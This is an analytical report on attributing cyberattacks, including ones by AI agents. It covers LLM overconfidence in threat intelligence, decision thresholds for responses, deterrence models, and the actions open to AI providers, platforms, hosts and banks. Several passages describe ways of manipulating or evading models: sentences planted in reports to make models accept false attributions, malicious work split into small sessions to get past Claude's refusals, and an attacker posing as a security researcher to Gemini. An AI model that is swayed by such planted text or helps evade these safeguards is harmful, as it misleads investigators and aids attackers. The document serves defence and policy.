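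*Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2. Given a group's name and description, the models got its country wrong 22 to 30% of the time. On this task, GPT-4o's confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points. Mezzi and colleagues called the models overconfident and inconsistent, but the inconsistency was modest, with average scores varying by no more than about 6 points when each prompt was repeated ten times.

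Training models for threat intelligence can make their attributions more accurate. In *CyLens* (2025), GPT-4o named the right attacker in 40% of cases, while two much smaller models with this training did so in 80% and 84%.

These models are now old, but newer ones have similar problems with confidence. Qian (2026), in *From Unreliable to Usable*, had two cheap models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, extract the attackers, software flaws and techniques from 315 threat reports. They typically stated a confidence of 80 to 90% or more, but only 5 to 32% of their answers were correct. The more powerful GPT-6.1-Sol was about as overconfident. The scoring was strict, because it counted every name outside a short list of main items as an error. Most errors were names that a report mentioned only as background, and hardly any were invented.

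Qian then took 45 reports and added a sentence to each, blaming the attack on the wrong organisation. DeepSeek's model accepted the false attribution in 73% of cases and GLM in 96%, both with high confidence. Qian did not run this test on GPT-6.1-Sol. An attacker who expects investigators to use such a model could plant a similar sentence in a file or a fake blog post. Asking a model the same question five times and counting how often it gave each answer helped decide what to check first. But repetition did not show that an answer was true, because the models also repeated false claims consistently.

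Those tests mostly used finished reports. Adamov and Carlsson instead gave GPT-4o a list of WhisperGate's technical traces and techniques and asked for the five most likely attackers. It gave Sandworm 80% and four other groups 70, 65, 60 and 55%. These were supposed to be rival explanations, so the percentages should total no more than 100%, but they add up to 330%. The model also treated Sandworm and APT28 as the same group, although they are different GRU units.

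After Adamov and Carlsson gave the model intelligence reports about Ember Bear, it ranked that group first, at 85%. Its explanation cited the new information that the data was "associated with" Ember Bear, so it seems to have treated the reports as the answer. They also tried eight conventional classifiers, and five returned Sandworm. Adamov and Carlsson conclude that AI with proper fine-tuning can solve the attribution problem, but their experiment does not support that, because an analyst who doesn't already know the answer can't choose the right reports to give the model.

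A language model can help by suggesting rival explanations or finding contradictions in a long file, because a person can check each suggestion. Analysts should not include the model's stated confidence in an attribution unless someone has tested that confidence on similar cases with known answers.

### How companies express confidence

When AI and security companies publish an attribution, they often leave out either the likelihood or the confidence.

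| Company | Wording | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "with high confidence" | A Chinese state-sponsored group ran GTG-1002 |
| Anthropic | "consistent with public reporting" | The link between GTG-20006 and Midnight Blizzard |
| OpenAI | "very likely" | Two scams originated in Cambodia |
| Google | "high confidence" | An AI model helped find and weaponize a software flaw |
| Microsoft | "novel and distinct Russian threat actor" | Cadet Blizzard, the group behind WhisperGate |

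In these examples, Anthropic and Google say how good they think their evidence is, but not how probable their conclusions are. "High confidence" probably implies a high likelihood, but readers cannot tell whether it means 75% or 99%. OpenAI gives a likelihood without a confidence level. "Very likely" would mean 80 to 95% on the US scale, but readers cannot tell whether OpenAI would expect one more piece of evidence to change its mind.

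Microsoft's phrase, from the title of its 2023 report on the group, states the conclusion as fact. Microsoft had earlier expressed its uncertainty through the temporary label DEV-0586. That works well for readers who know the naming system, but a journalist could easily mistake such a label for the name of an established group.

According to Adamov and Carlsson, ESET attributed WhisperGate and other destructive attacks to Sandworm "with varying degrees of confidence". A reader can't tell from this phrase how sure ESET was about any one of them. Anyone who has to act on such a report should ask the company for a separate likelihood and confidence level for each claim, and for the evidence that would change them.

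## Deciding how much confidence each response needs

Before acting on an attribution, a responder has to decide what must be true to justify the response, and what happens if it isn't. The freight company in Rotterdam can block the server in Finland as long as that server is attacking it, no matter who rents the server. The model provider can ban an account if somebody misused it. Police need to identify a person to arrest. A state needs to attribute the attack to another state before taking a countermeasure, which is an otherwise unlawful step allowed in response to that other state's unlawful act.

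Some mistakes are also harder to undo than others. If the server turns out to be harmless, the company can unblock it in a minute. Police who arrest the wrong person can release them but can't give back a lost job.

### The break-even probability

Let *p* be the probability that the necessary claim is true. Let *B* be the gain from acting if it is true and *C* the cost of acting if it is false, both compared with doing nothing. Acting then brings an expected gain of *pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*, which is positive when

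*p > C / (C + B)*

If a correct warning saves a shipping company four days of disruption and a false alarm wastes one day, then B = 4, C = 1, and the threshold is 20%. If a security firm issued five warnings at that probability, one would save four days and the other four would waste one day each, so the days saved would equal the days wasted. A public accusation might do 19 times as much harm if wrong as it does good if right. With C = 19 and B = 1, the threshold is 95%.

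Only the ratio of C to B matters, so decision-makers can judge how much worse a wrongful accusation is than a missed one without assigning a dollar value to a ruined reputation. The evidence has to bring the odds that the attribution is correct to at least C to B, which is 19 to 1 for the accusation.

The formula comes from medicine. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) credits it to Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, who used it to find how probable a disease must be before a doctor should treat it. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives two examples. Doctors may treat malaria even when it isn't very probable, because it can kill quickly, but they want to be nearly certain of cancer before starting chemotherapy.

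B is easy to misjudge because it measures what the response changes, which can be small even when the attack is very serious. If the intruder has already copied everything and left, blocking the server prevents little harm.

The threshold also depends on values. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a factor for how heavily a patient weighs the harms of treatment against those of the disease. Likewise, two banks with identical evidence can reasonably disagree about freezing an account. A bank that considers a wrongful freeze as bad as a missed fraud has a threshold of 50%, while one that considers it twice as bad has a threshold of 67%.

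### What the formula leaves out

The formula compares acting now with never acting, but a responder can often wait for more evidence. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), by Pauker and Kassirer, accounts for this option by setting two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor should neither test nor treat below the lower threshold, treat without further tests above the upper one, and test only between the two.

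More evidence is useful only if it could change the decision. In an example from the National Academies, a patient has a 98% chance of having a disease if an exercise test is abnormal and a 76% chance if it is normal. A doctor who would treat at 76% has no reason to order the test. An investigator deciding whether to spend three months on a foreign records request can likewise ask whether the records could change the response.

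Whether a responder can undo a step affects C. Suspending an account for a day harms its owner much less than deleting it, if somebody reviews the suspension. Without a review, the harm is about the same.

The responder may not be the one harmed by its mistake. A provider that wrongly suspends the Ohio design studio loses a few days' fees, but the studio may lose a client. If the provider counts only its own loss, it will set the threshold too low. A bank that has to compensate customers for wrongful freezes but not for missed frauds has an incentive to set it too high. A state that takes countermeasures against the wrong state may break international law, even if its mistake was reasonable.

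Finally, *p* is a likelihood, and the formula does not account for the quality of the evidence behind it. This hardly matters for a reversible step, because the responder can correct it when the estimate changes. Before taking an irreversible step, the responder should want high confidence in the estimate as well as a high likelihood.

### A ladder of responses

The ladder below is a synthesis, not an official scale. The percentages are rough judgements about typical downsides and benefits, and a particular case may justify quite different ones. Courts and sanctions authorities have their own standards of proof, which they don't express as percentages.

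| Response | What has to be true | Level | Minimum likelihood | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn possible victims | An attack of this kind could reach them | None | 20% | Low |
| Block a server | The server is taking part in the attack | Machine | 30% | Low |
| Suspend an account pending review | Someone misused the account | Account | 50% | Low to moderate |
| Freeze a payment briefly | The money came from fraud | Account | 50% | Low to moderate |
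| Refer to police | Someone committed a crime, and the records could help identify them | Account or person | 60% | Moderate |
| Name publicly | The named party carried out the attack | Group, organisation or state | 90% | High |
| Impose sanctions | The target took part in the attack or supported it | Person, organisation or state body | 90% | High |
| Prosecute | A particular person committed a crime, and a court can hear the evidence | Person | 95% | High |
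| Retaliate | A state is legally responsible | State | Above 95% | High |

The required confidence rises most between referring a case to police and naming somebody publicly, because police can investigate a referral and drop it, but a publisher who retracts an accusation can't make readers forget it.

### One attack at 92%

The shipping intrusions show why a single probability can't settle every response. Suppose analysts put the probability that group A was responsible at 92%, the result of the odds calculation with little weight on tradecraft.

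Warnings and blocks don't depend on that figure. The logs show the server in Finland sending commands, so the company can block it even if group A wasn't involved in the attack.

The probability that group A is responsible just clears the 90% threshold for naming it, but falls to 88% if the clues about working hours and language came from one file. The analysts should check that file before they publish. They could also accept a lower threshold if "group A" is only a label for a cluster, since a mistake would then mislead other analysts but wouldn't implicate any identifiable person.

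Each further claim lowers the probability that the whole account is true. Suppose that, if group A is responsible, there is an 80% chance that the contractor's 23-year-old employee ran the agent for it. The probability that both claims are true is 0.92 × 0.80, or 74%. That may justify a referral to police but not a prosecution. If group A is responsible and there is a 60% chance that the ministry directed its attack, the probability that group A attacked at the ministry's direction is only 55%. A government that sanctioned the ministry because "the attribution is 92% certain" would be mistaking the probability that group A was responsible for the probability that the ministry directed the attack.

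More evidence would help with some of these decisions. Suppose searching a model provider's logs would confirm group A's role half the time if the group carried out the attack and 1% of the time if it didn't. A confirmation would raise the probability that group A was responsible from 92% to 99.8%, and a failed search would lower it to 85%. Somebody who needs 95% confidence to act should ask for the logs, unless the delay would be very harmful. Somebody who needs only 20% would act either way, so they have no reason to wait.

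### Degrees of state responsibility

"The state did it" can refer to several claims. In *Beyond Attribution*, Healey (2012) proposed a spectrum of ten such claims, which Smith and colleagues used to study Russian influence operations.

| Category | The government's role |
|---|---|
| State-prohibited | Helps to stop an attack by third parties |
| State-prohibited-but-inadequate | Cooperates but can't stop it |
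| State-ignored | Knows about it but won't act |
| State-encouraged | Encourages the third parties as a matter of policy |
| State-shaped | Gives them some support |
| State-coordinated | Coordinates them, for example by suggesting details |
| State-ordered | Directs them to attack on its behalf |
| State-rogue-conducted | Has lost control of the government personnel who attack |
| State-executed | Attacks with forces under its direct control |
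| State-integrated | Attacks with a combination of its own forces and third parties |

The Rotterdam case is probably "state-encouraged", because the ministry buys data without asking where it comes from. If the ministry also gave the contractor a list of targets, the case would move towards "state-coordinated".

Healey thinks analysts suffer from "attribution fixation", the belief that they can't judge which country was behind an attack until they have identified the attacking machines. He argues that who is to blame can matter more to policymakers than who did it. He would hold countries responsible for major attacks that come from their territory or that their citizens carry out.

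It can be much easier to show that a government ignored an attack than that it ordered one. A series of unanswered requests for help might be enough to show that it ignored the attack, whereas an order is likely to be secret. But the weaker claim supports weaker responses. According to Chatham House (2026), the legal threshold for attributing a proxy's behaviour to a state is not easily met. Canada's official position, which the NATO-accredited research centre CCDCOE reproduces, is that a state is responsible for a non-state group that acts on its instructions or under its direction or control. A state-ordered attack fits that description, but a state-encouraged one probably doesn't. Canada also distinguishes legal attribution from technical identification and public denunciation, so a government can have enough evidence for one and not for another.

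Territory is also a poor guide to blame for attacks by AI agents. The Rotterdam attack passed through a server in Finland and an account in Ohio, but neither the Finnish nor the US government was involved. If Finland helps to shut the server down, Healey's term for its role is "state-prohibited". His approach works better after investigators have asked a government for help and seen how it responds.

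### When blaming an attacker pays

Even a government that is certain who attacked it may be better off staying silent. *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) models this choice as a game between an attacker and a victim.

The attacker is either vulnerable to blame, because it would lose something if the victim accused it, or not vulnerable. The victim may not know which. If it blames a vulnerable attacker, it gains *g*. If it blames an invulnerable one, it loses *C*, perhaps because it looks weak or the attacker hits back. Silence costs *n*, for example in public anger. With *v* as the probability that the attacker is vulnerable, the victim should blame it when

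*v > (C − n) / (g + C)*

If silence does no harm, this is the same formula as before, with *g* in place of *B*. But *v* measures whether blame would hurt the attacker, so a victim can be sure of the culprit and still fall below the threshold.

Suppose C = 6 and g = 2. If staying silent does the victim no harm, it should blame the attacker only when *v* is above 75%. If public anger raises the harm from silence to 4, the threshold drops to 25%, even though the evidence is no better. Edwards and colleagues see this effect in the 2016 hacking of the Democratic National Committee (DNC), when growing public pressure led the United States to blame Russia although President Obama doubted that shaming would work. By contrast, Syria did not immediately acknowledge an Israeli attack on a nuclear facility it was building. It probably knew who was responsible, but it had no good way to respond and would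 have looked weaker after an accusation.

Edwards and colleagues conclude that a victim rarely benefits from improving its own ability to attribute attacks. An attacker that is invulnerable to blame will attack anyway, and a vulnerable one will attack if it gains more than it would lose from being blamed. The only effective ways to deter an attack are to reduce the gain or increase the loss.

That conclusion is too broad even for their own model. Suppose a vulnerable attacker would gain 2 from an attack and lose 10 if blamed, and the victim will accuse it only if the victim knows enough. The attacker will attack only if it thinks there is less than a 20% chance that the victim knows enough. If the attacker hears that attribution has improved, its estimate can rise above 20%, which would deter the attack. The model also includes only the effects of blame on the victim and the attacker. Publishing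 an attribution can help other organisations recognise the same group, which is a good reason to name even an attacker that doesn't care about being blamed.

### Why better detection can weaken deterrence

Most governments face more than one possible attacker. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models a defender facing several attackers, at most one of whom gets an opportunity to attack at a time. The defender sees an imperfect signal of what happened and then decides whom to retaliate against, if anyone.

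The defender can make three kinds of mistake, and each has happened:

- **False alarm:** In 2018, the DNC told the FBI about an apparent Russian attempt to get into its voter database. Hackers working for the Michigan Democratic Party had been simulating an attack.
- **Detection failure:** Iran blamed faulty parts, incompetence or sabotage by insiders while Stuxnet was wrecking its centrifuges.
- **Misidentification:** In 1998, US investigators attributed intrusions into military computers to Iraq, and the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to come from. Three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel were responsible.

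In the model, retaliation is worth *y* against the guilty party and *y* − 1 against an innocent one. The defender therefore retaliates when its belief in a suspect's guilt exceeds 1 − *y*. This is the general threshold with B = *y* and C = 1 − *y*.

The model also accounts for how suspects affect each other. When one country attacks more often, the defender becomes quicker to suspect it and slower to suspect the others, which can then attack with less risk. As Wolitzky explained to MIT News, a defender that automatically blames Russia or China for every attack leaves North Korea and Iran free to launch their own.

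A hypothetical example in the paper shows how better detection can make things worse. Iran is the defender, and Israel and Saudi Arabia are the possible attackers. Iran retaliates only if it is more than 75% sure who attacked. At first, it misses a third of each country's attacks. The other two-thirds of Israel's attacks look Israeli, while a third of Saudi Arabia's attacks look Israeli and a third look Saudi. In equilibrium, Israel uses 80% of its opportunities to attack and Saudi Arabia uses 50%. When an attack looks Israeli, the chance that it is Israeli is 16/21, or 76%, so Iran retaliates. Every attack that looks Saudi comes from Saudi Arabia.

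Now suppose Iran starts to detect the Israeli attacks that it used to miss, but those attacks look Saudi. The chance that a Saudi-looking attack really is Saudi falls from 100% to 38%, so Iran stops retaliating against Saudi Arabia. Saudi Arabia then attacks at every opportunity. Some of its attacks look Israeli, so the chance that an Israeli-looking attack really is Israeli falls to 62%. Iran stops retaliating against Israel too, and Israel also attacks at every opportunity, even though Iran now detects every Israeli attack.

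Something similar could happen with AI agents. A new tool might reveal thousands of intrusions that defenders used to miss, all by agents running the same public framework. If those intrusions resemble the work of a state group that also uses the framework, defenders will have more attacks to respond to and less reason to blame the state for any one of them.

Even a clue that never implicates the wrong country can lead to more attacks. In another example, the United States suspects North Korea when an attack comes from North Korean servers, and then discovers a snippet of code that only North Korea uses. The snippet appears in only a quarter of North Korea's attacks. When it is missing, American analysts become more inclined to suspect a false alarm, so the United States retaliates less often. North Korea then takes 33% of its opportunities to attack, up from 25%.

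These examples use numbers chosen to show what is possible, not estimates of what happens. Baliga and colleagues also prove that several improvements always help in their model, including fewer false alarms and better detection that leaves identification unaffected. All of this assumes that attackers know roughly how well the defender can detect and identify them. Spies who expect no retaliation, whatever the evidence, won't respond to any of these changes.

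The model fits some known cases. It predicts that a false flag will more often point to an aggressive country whose attacks are easy to recognise. North Korea was already notorious for hacking Sony Pictures when the GRU planted traces of Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group, in the Olympic Destroyer malware.

It also implies that a defender can deter more attacks by committing in advance to how it will respond, though it may be best to promise less retaliation when the evidence is ambiguous. Another implication is that adding a milder form of retaliation to the ladder of responses can weaken deterrence, because an unsure defender may choose it over a harsher one. This is an argument against token sanctions, but much less so against blocks and suspensions, which are useful because they stop attacks, whether or not they punish anybody.

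### Acting without attribution

Many useful responses don't require knowing who the attacker is. Police in Singapore and Hong Kong recovered the $499,000 from the deepfake Zoom fraud without announcing a suspect. A company can repair a software flaw, replace stolen passwords and restore its files without identifying the attacker. Participants in the Stimson Center's Geneva workshop stressed that this work should go on alongside attribution. A defence that leaves nothing worth stealing also works against attackers who don't care about blame, a type included in Edwards and colleagues' model.

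The usual reply is that attackers who suffer no consequences come back. The Stimson Center's *Beyond Denial* (2025) argues that better defences have not deterred attackers, and notes that Microsoft reportedly blocks 600 million attacks on its customers a day. CSIS's *Creating Accountability for Global Cyber Norms* likewise says a failure to respond seems to encourage opponents. Criminals who use AI can return easily. The hacktivist GTG-50029, for example, could switch to another stolen key whenever one stopped working, so closing a single account achieved little.

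However, 600 million blocked attacks are evidence that attackers keep trying, but not that punishment would stop them. Microsoft funded the report and would benefit if governments did more to deter attacks on its customers. The Stimson Center itself says that policymakers often won't accept the consequences of imposing penalties large enough to matter. Speakers at its Geneva workshop were also unsure whether public attribution changes attackers' behaviour, and thought its effect might be fading.

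The case for acting before attribution is very strong for warnings, blocks and freezes, and acting early doesn't conflict with attribution as long as responders save the evidence. It is harder to decide whether to leave an attacker active to learn more. A provider that suspends the Ohio account at once ends the theft but may never find out who the thief is. If it watches for two more days, it may find the contractor, but more companies will lose their data in the meantime. It should wait only if it can limit that harm, for example by warning the victims, and expects to learn something that somebody will act on.

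### Attacks at machine speed

AI agents can finish an intrusion before anyone has read the first alert. Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026) argue in *When AI Agents Attack* that this leaves people less time to respond, and that Europe needs AI defences that can contain intrusions faster. They also warn that attribution is becoming more vulnerable to machine-generated false signals.

Faster attacks lower the confidence needed for containment because they can do more damage while defenders wait. Suppose isolating a computer for an hour normally prevents as much harm when the suspicion is right as it causes when the suspicion is wrong, which gives a threshold of 50%. If an agent could reach the company's backups within that hour, isolation might prevent nine times as much harm as a false alarm would cause, and the threshold would fall to 10%. An automatic system could reasonably isolate a computer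 on such weak suspicion, as long as the isolation ends by itself unless a person renews it.

Attackers can also exploit low thresholds. If an attacker knows that a company blocks any address it considers at least 10% likely to be malicious, they can send suspicious traffic that seems to come from the company's suppliers, so that the company blocks them and cuts off its own deliveries. Companies that use automatic blocking therefore need a list of connections that only a person may block.

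None of this lowers the confidence needed for punishment. Sanctions imposed a month later prevent about as much future harm, and they do just as much damage if the target is innocent. Investigators can use AI to save time too, as Hugging Face did, though finding the agent's owner took longer than reconstructing the attack.

Automatic retaliation would be especially dangerous. In 1998, it could have struck Iraq before investigators found the three teenagers. Csernatoni and Pawlak want political approval and a documented risk assessment for high-risk uses of autonomous systems, and retaliation should clearly require both. Baliga and colleagues note that the United States has already delegated many decisions about cyber retaliation to the head of its Cyber Command, and their model gives some support to committing in advance. A government can still commit in advance to what it will do once it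 has identified the attacker, and leave the identification to people with time to check it.

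## What AI developers, platforms and other companies can do

Companies can often act on an attack before any government does, because their terms of service already allow them to close an account or switch off a server. But companies also act against innocent customers, who may be able to object only through a web form.

### AI developers and model providers

A provider can ban an account without knowing the user's name. It needs to know what the user did, which its logs usually record. Anthropic's terms let it warn, suspend or ban users who break its usage policy, and it also bans accounts opened from countries it doesn't serve.

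Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports that the company banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. It had banned 1.45 million in the previous six months. The newer figure is about 63,000 accounts a day, far too many for people to investigate one by one. It includes bans for every kind of violation, so it is not a count of attackers.

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 560 had used Claude to write malware, and only 54 had used it to move from machine to machine inside a network. Many bans therefore come while the attacker is still preparing. They stop Claude from helping further, but any malware it has already written still works.

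Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score out of 100. They assigned up to 35 points for the threat the user posed, including their intent and skill, up to 35 for how much the model could help, and up to 30 for actual or potential harm. An account can score highly even if nobody knows whose it is. The share of accounts rated at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, though Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the increase.

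The study covers only Claude accounts that Anthropic caught and had enough information to classify. It can't show how attackers use other companies' models or how many attackers Anthropic missed.

Providers can also take steps short of banning a user. Anthropic blocks some requests as they arrive, such as requests for help with ransomware, and can require a suspicious user to prove their identity. Blocking works less well when the user divides the work into harmless-looking pieces. Anthropic found that Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but was less consistent when the developer spread the work over smaller sessions.

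After banning an attacker, a provider can use what it learned to detect later attacks. Google Threat Intelligence Group disabled the accounts and projects of several state-backed groups, and Google DeepMind used the findings to improve its detectors and Gemini. This doesn't require attribution either, since a detector can flag a method regardless of who uses it.

### Banning at once or watching first

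Banning an account also stops the provider from seeing what an operation does next. In one of Anthropic's weapons cases, a group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket, then test-fired the rocket. Within hours, the group asked Claude why the test had apparently failed. If Anthropic had banned the group a day earlier, it might never have learned about the test. But with the account still open, the group could have used Claude's answers to build a better rocket.

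Investigators can limit this harm by blocking dangerous requests while leaving the account open, but a careful attacker may notice the refusals and leave. They can also close accounts in stages. In the GTG-1002 espionage case, Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation, banned accounts as it identified them and notified affected organisations.

More attribution can make a ban more effective. If a provider closes one account in a network of 50, it warns the operator and leaves 49 open. Anthropic tries to find the organisation behind suspicious proxy accounts, which relay other people's requests, so that it can act against all of that organisation's accounts. It needs to establish only that the accounts belong together and who controls them, not whether a government pays for the work.

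### Whether banned users come back

Many do, as these cases show. In two of them, companies were trying to copy Claude's abilities by training their own models on its answers.

| User | What stopped or hindered them | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| A platform that gave researchers in unsupported countries hidden access to Claude | Anthropic banned its accounts in May 2026 | The operator was back within days and began sending prompts that Claude would refuse to more permissive models |
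| Operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba | Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts | They quickly moved to a second pool of accounts |
| Researchers at Zhipu, a Chinese AI developer | Safeguards on Claude Fable spoiled their results | They switched to an older Claude model and another US company's model, whose safeguards they considered weaker |
| A likely Russian influence operation | OpenAI had already acted against it | It returned to ChatGPT and wrote video prompts apparently meant for other models |

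The last case comes from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), which also describes a growing number of banned users who seemed to be using several models.

None of this shows how often banned users return. If a provider never detects a banned user again, it can't easily tell whether they gave up, moved to another company or came back with a better disguise. Published cases are also more likely to involve returning users who were careless enough to get caught again.

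A ban can be useful even if the attacker returns, because they have to spend time and money on new accounts and may have to settle for a weaker model. A returning user can also reveal more about their work. The platform in the table had served virologists, and Anthropic learned from the platform's later activity that one project on making a virus more dangerous had probably gone beyond a funding proposal.

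### Stolen keys

If an attacker is using a stolen API key, banning the account punishes the wrong person. The provider can instead revoke the key, leave the rest of the account open and tell the owner. The agent in Rotterdam would lose access to the model at its next request, and the Ohio design studio could create a new key and keep working.

A new key won't help for long if the thief still has access to the customer's computers. One criminal ran websites that offered cheap access to AI models and got visitors to install a program that stole their logins. Resetting a victim's key or account didn't stop the program from collecting new logins from the same device. When a provider warns a customer about a stolen key, it should therefore tell them to find out how the key leaked before using a new one. In the ShinyHunters cases, Anthropic banned the attackers' accounts and worked with victims.

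Revoking the key also protects the customer from an automatic penalty. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* says that warnings to API customers depend on violations across the whole account, so a thief's requests could count against every program the studio runs, including those it built for clients.

### Wrongful bans and security researchers

In April 2026, Anthropic cut off Belo, a company with more than 60 Claude accounts. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026) reports that the notice didn't say which rule Belo had broken and that the only way to object was a Google form. Anthropic restored access after 15 hours, and the only apparent explanation was that the ban had been a false positive. Belo's chief executive had complained publicly by then, so it is unclear how long a company with less publicity would have waited.

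OpenAI has made similar mistakes. On 5 June 2026, it wrongly suspended some users and restored their access in under three hours, according to a copy of its status page in Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026).

A person banned by Anthropic can log in and fill out an appeal form. If Anthropic has paused a whole organisation, its members can request a review. Anthropic doesn't promise an answer by any date and warns of delays on its help page. Most banned users can still export at least some of their data, which matters to a business that keeps its work in Claude.

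| Period | Bans | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

The higher success rate may mean that Anthropic made more mistakes, that it reviewed appeals more generously, or both. More than 42,000 of the 11.4 million bans may have been mistaken, because some innocent users never appeal. A process that grants one appeal in nine is clearly worth having, and a customer's business may depend on how fast it works.

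Security researchers are especially likely to look like attackers because they test the same flaws and often use the same tools. Hugging Face found that commercial models wouldn't help it analyse the attack on its own systems. Anthropic runs a verification programme that lets approved defenders continue with work its safeguards might otherwise block. A provider can impose a restriction without knowing who the user is, but it needs to know before lifting one.

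A user's own word is not enough to show that their work is legitimate. APT31, a Chinese state-backed group, told Gemini that it was a security researcher trying out a hacking tool. Even a real record of reporting flaws may not be enough. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate claimed to have collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that they had also broken into and extorted. A provider can ask for confirmation from the user's employer or written permission from the owner of the system being tested. Independent researchers may have neither, so they need a human reviewer who can examine their work.

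### Social platforms

A social platform can remove a network of accounts for working together under false identities, even if every post is legal. It needs good evidence of coordination and concealment but doesn't need to identify a sponsor. X seems to have done this with the accounts that falsely claimed ChatGPT had leaked their data. By the time OpenAI published its findings, X had apparently suspended all the accounts on its own.

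Operators plan for such removals. In the campaign against US data centres, the operators wrote a report on Facebook that recommended keeping backup accounts and separating the accounts' activities so that Facebook wouldn't detect the coordination. A platform that removes only the accounts currently posting may leave the backups in place.

Labels are a milder response. Platforms can label an outlet as state-controlled or an image as AI-made, but these are separate claims and need separate evidence. An AI label doesn't identify who is behind a post. Platforms can apply state-media labels only to outlets whose connection to a state is known, and Twitter, now X, dropped its own in April 2023.

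The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate, including those from fake accounts. It doesn't require them to find out who runs a network of fake accounts, or to remove every false statement. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking these rules.

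In December 2024, the European Commission opened proceedings against TikTok over its handling of risks to Romania's presidential election. A year later, it fined X €120 million. One reason was that X sold blue "verified" ticks without properly checking who the buyers were, which could mislead users about who was behind an account. The Commission also found that X had failed to give researchers proper access to public data.

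Such access matters because platforms' threat reporting is mostly voluntary. Twitter used to publish archives of posts from state-linked networks it had removed, but stopped after Elon Musk bought the company in 2022. Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool many researchers used to follow public posts, in August 2024. Since October 2025, researchers approved under the DSA have been able to request some non-public data from the largest platforms. AI developers now publish detailed reports on influence operations, but these reports can't replace a platform's records of who logged in and which accounts shared a device.

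### Fake complaints against dissidents

A state can also misuse a platform's rules to silence critics. The Chinese operation in OpenAI's February 2026 report claimed that its thousands of abusive complaints got a government critic's X account restricted. Anthropic later found another operation linked to China planning mass complaints against Uyghur journalists abroad, especially those at the Uyghur Post. An Iranian unit used Claude to build a bot that files mass complaints on Telegram.

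The platform then has to ask who is behind the complaints as well as who is behind the account. A thousand complaints from one office should count for little more than one complaint. If the complaints share wording or come from accounts created in the same week, they are better evidence against the people complaining than against the journalist. The platform should also check any official document with the court or agency that supposedly issued it, because the Chinese operation used forgeries.

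The DSA gives the journalist several ways to object if they use the platform in the EU. The platform normally has to explain its decision and give them at least six months to complain for free, and it can't use software alone to decide the complaint. The journalist can also go to a certified dispute body, whose decision isn't binding, or to court. If someone frequently files clearly unfounded complaints, the platform must warn them and then temporarily stop handling their complaints if they continue.

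These rights are useful only if the journalist can present evidence. In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram didn't let users explain their appeals or attach supporting material. A dissident would need to provide such explanations or material to show that the complaints were coordinated.

### Cloud hosts and domain registrars

A hosting company can disconnect a server within minutes of confirming that it is attacking someone. The company's contract with the customer usually allows this, and under the DSA a host in the EU can become liable for illegal content that it knows about and doesn't act on promptly. Before disconnecting the server, the company should copy the disk and logs, because the server in Finland may hold the Rotterdam agent's notes.

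Some hosts can take down a whole operation by closing one account. The French agency LKM Company's 70 fake news sites looked independent but all ran from one deployment. Anthropic published the deployment's identifier so that other companies could act on it. The host can close the account without knowing which clients paid for the articles.

A registrar, the company that sells domain names, can suspend a name so that browsers no longer find the site. Since April 2024, contracts with ICANN, the organisation that coordinates domain names, have required registrars to act promptly when they have actionable evidence that a domain is being used for phishing, malware or a few similar abuses. This requirement does not cover fake news. National domains such as .fi and .nl follow their own rules.

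Suspending a domain name stops it from working but leaves it with its owner, whereas seizing it transfers control to somebody else, usually by court order. After a seizure, investigators can direct the attacker's malware to their own server and see which infected computers try to connect, which helps them find and warn victims. They couldn't do this if the name were only suspended.

The owner of the domain may be a victim too. GTG-50029 hid a back door among the font files on one victim's website. Suspending that domain would have stopped the attacker from reaching the back door through the domain name, but it would also have taken down the victim's site and probably its email. Having the owner remove the harmful files is usually better. This owner also had to avoid restoring the site from its backups, because the attacker had infected them. A host covered by the DSA must give the customer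 reasons for a restriction. Only online platforms must also offer the free complaint procedure, and small platforms are exempt.

### Banks

A bank often has only seconds to decide whether to send a payment. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to delay a payment until the end of the fourth business day after they receive the order. To do so, they need reasonable grounds to suspect that somebody has deceived the customer, but they don't have to identify a suspect. They must use the time to contact the customer or another party.

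Banks in the euro area must also compare the recipient's name with the account number before a transfer. In the Ghent case, the caller would have had to give the bookkeeper the mule's real name or let her see a warning that the names didn't match. She could still have ignored the warning, especially if she believed the voice was her director's.

Once the money has gone, the rules on refunds vary widely.

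| Place | Who can get a refund | Who pays | Important gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Consumers, charities and very small businesses tricked into a bank transfer within the country, up to £85,000 | The sending and receiving banks, half each | Larger companies and payments abroad |
| EU | Customers whose payment somebody else made without permission; rules that negotiators agreed in November 2025 would add victims of fraudsters posing as their bank | The bank, which could recover money from a platform that had left reported fraud online | Victims of someone posing as their boss |
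| Singapore | Victims of certain phishing scams, if a bank or telephone company failed in a set duty | The company that failed, with banks first in line | Victims who authorised the payment themselves |
| United States | Consumers whose payment somebody else made without permission | The bank | Most payments that the victim was tricked into sending |

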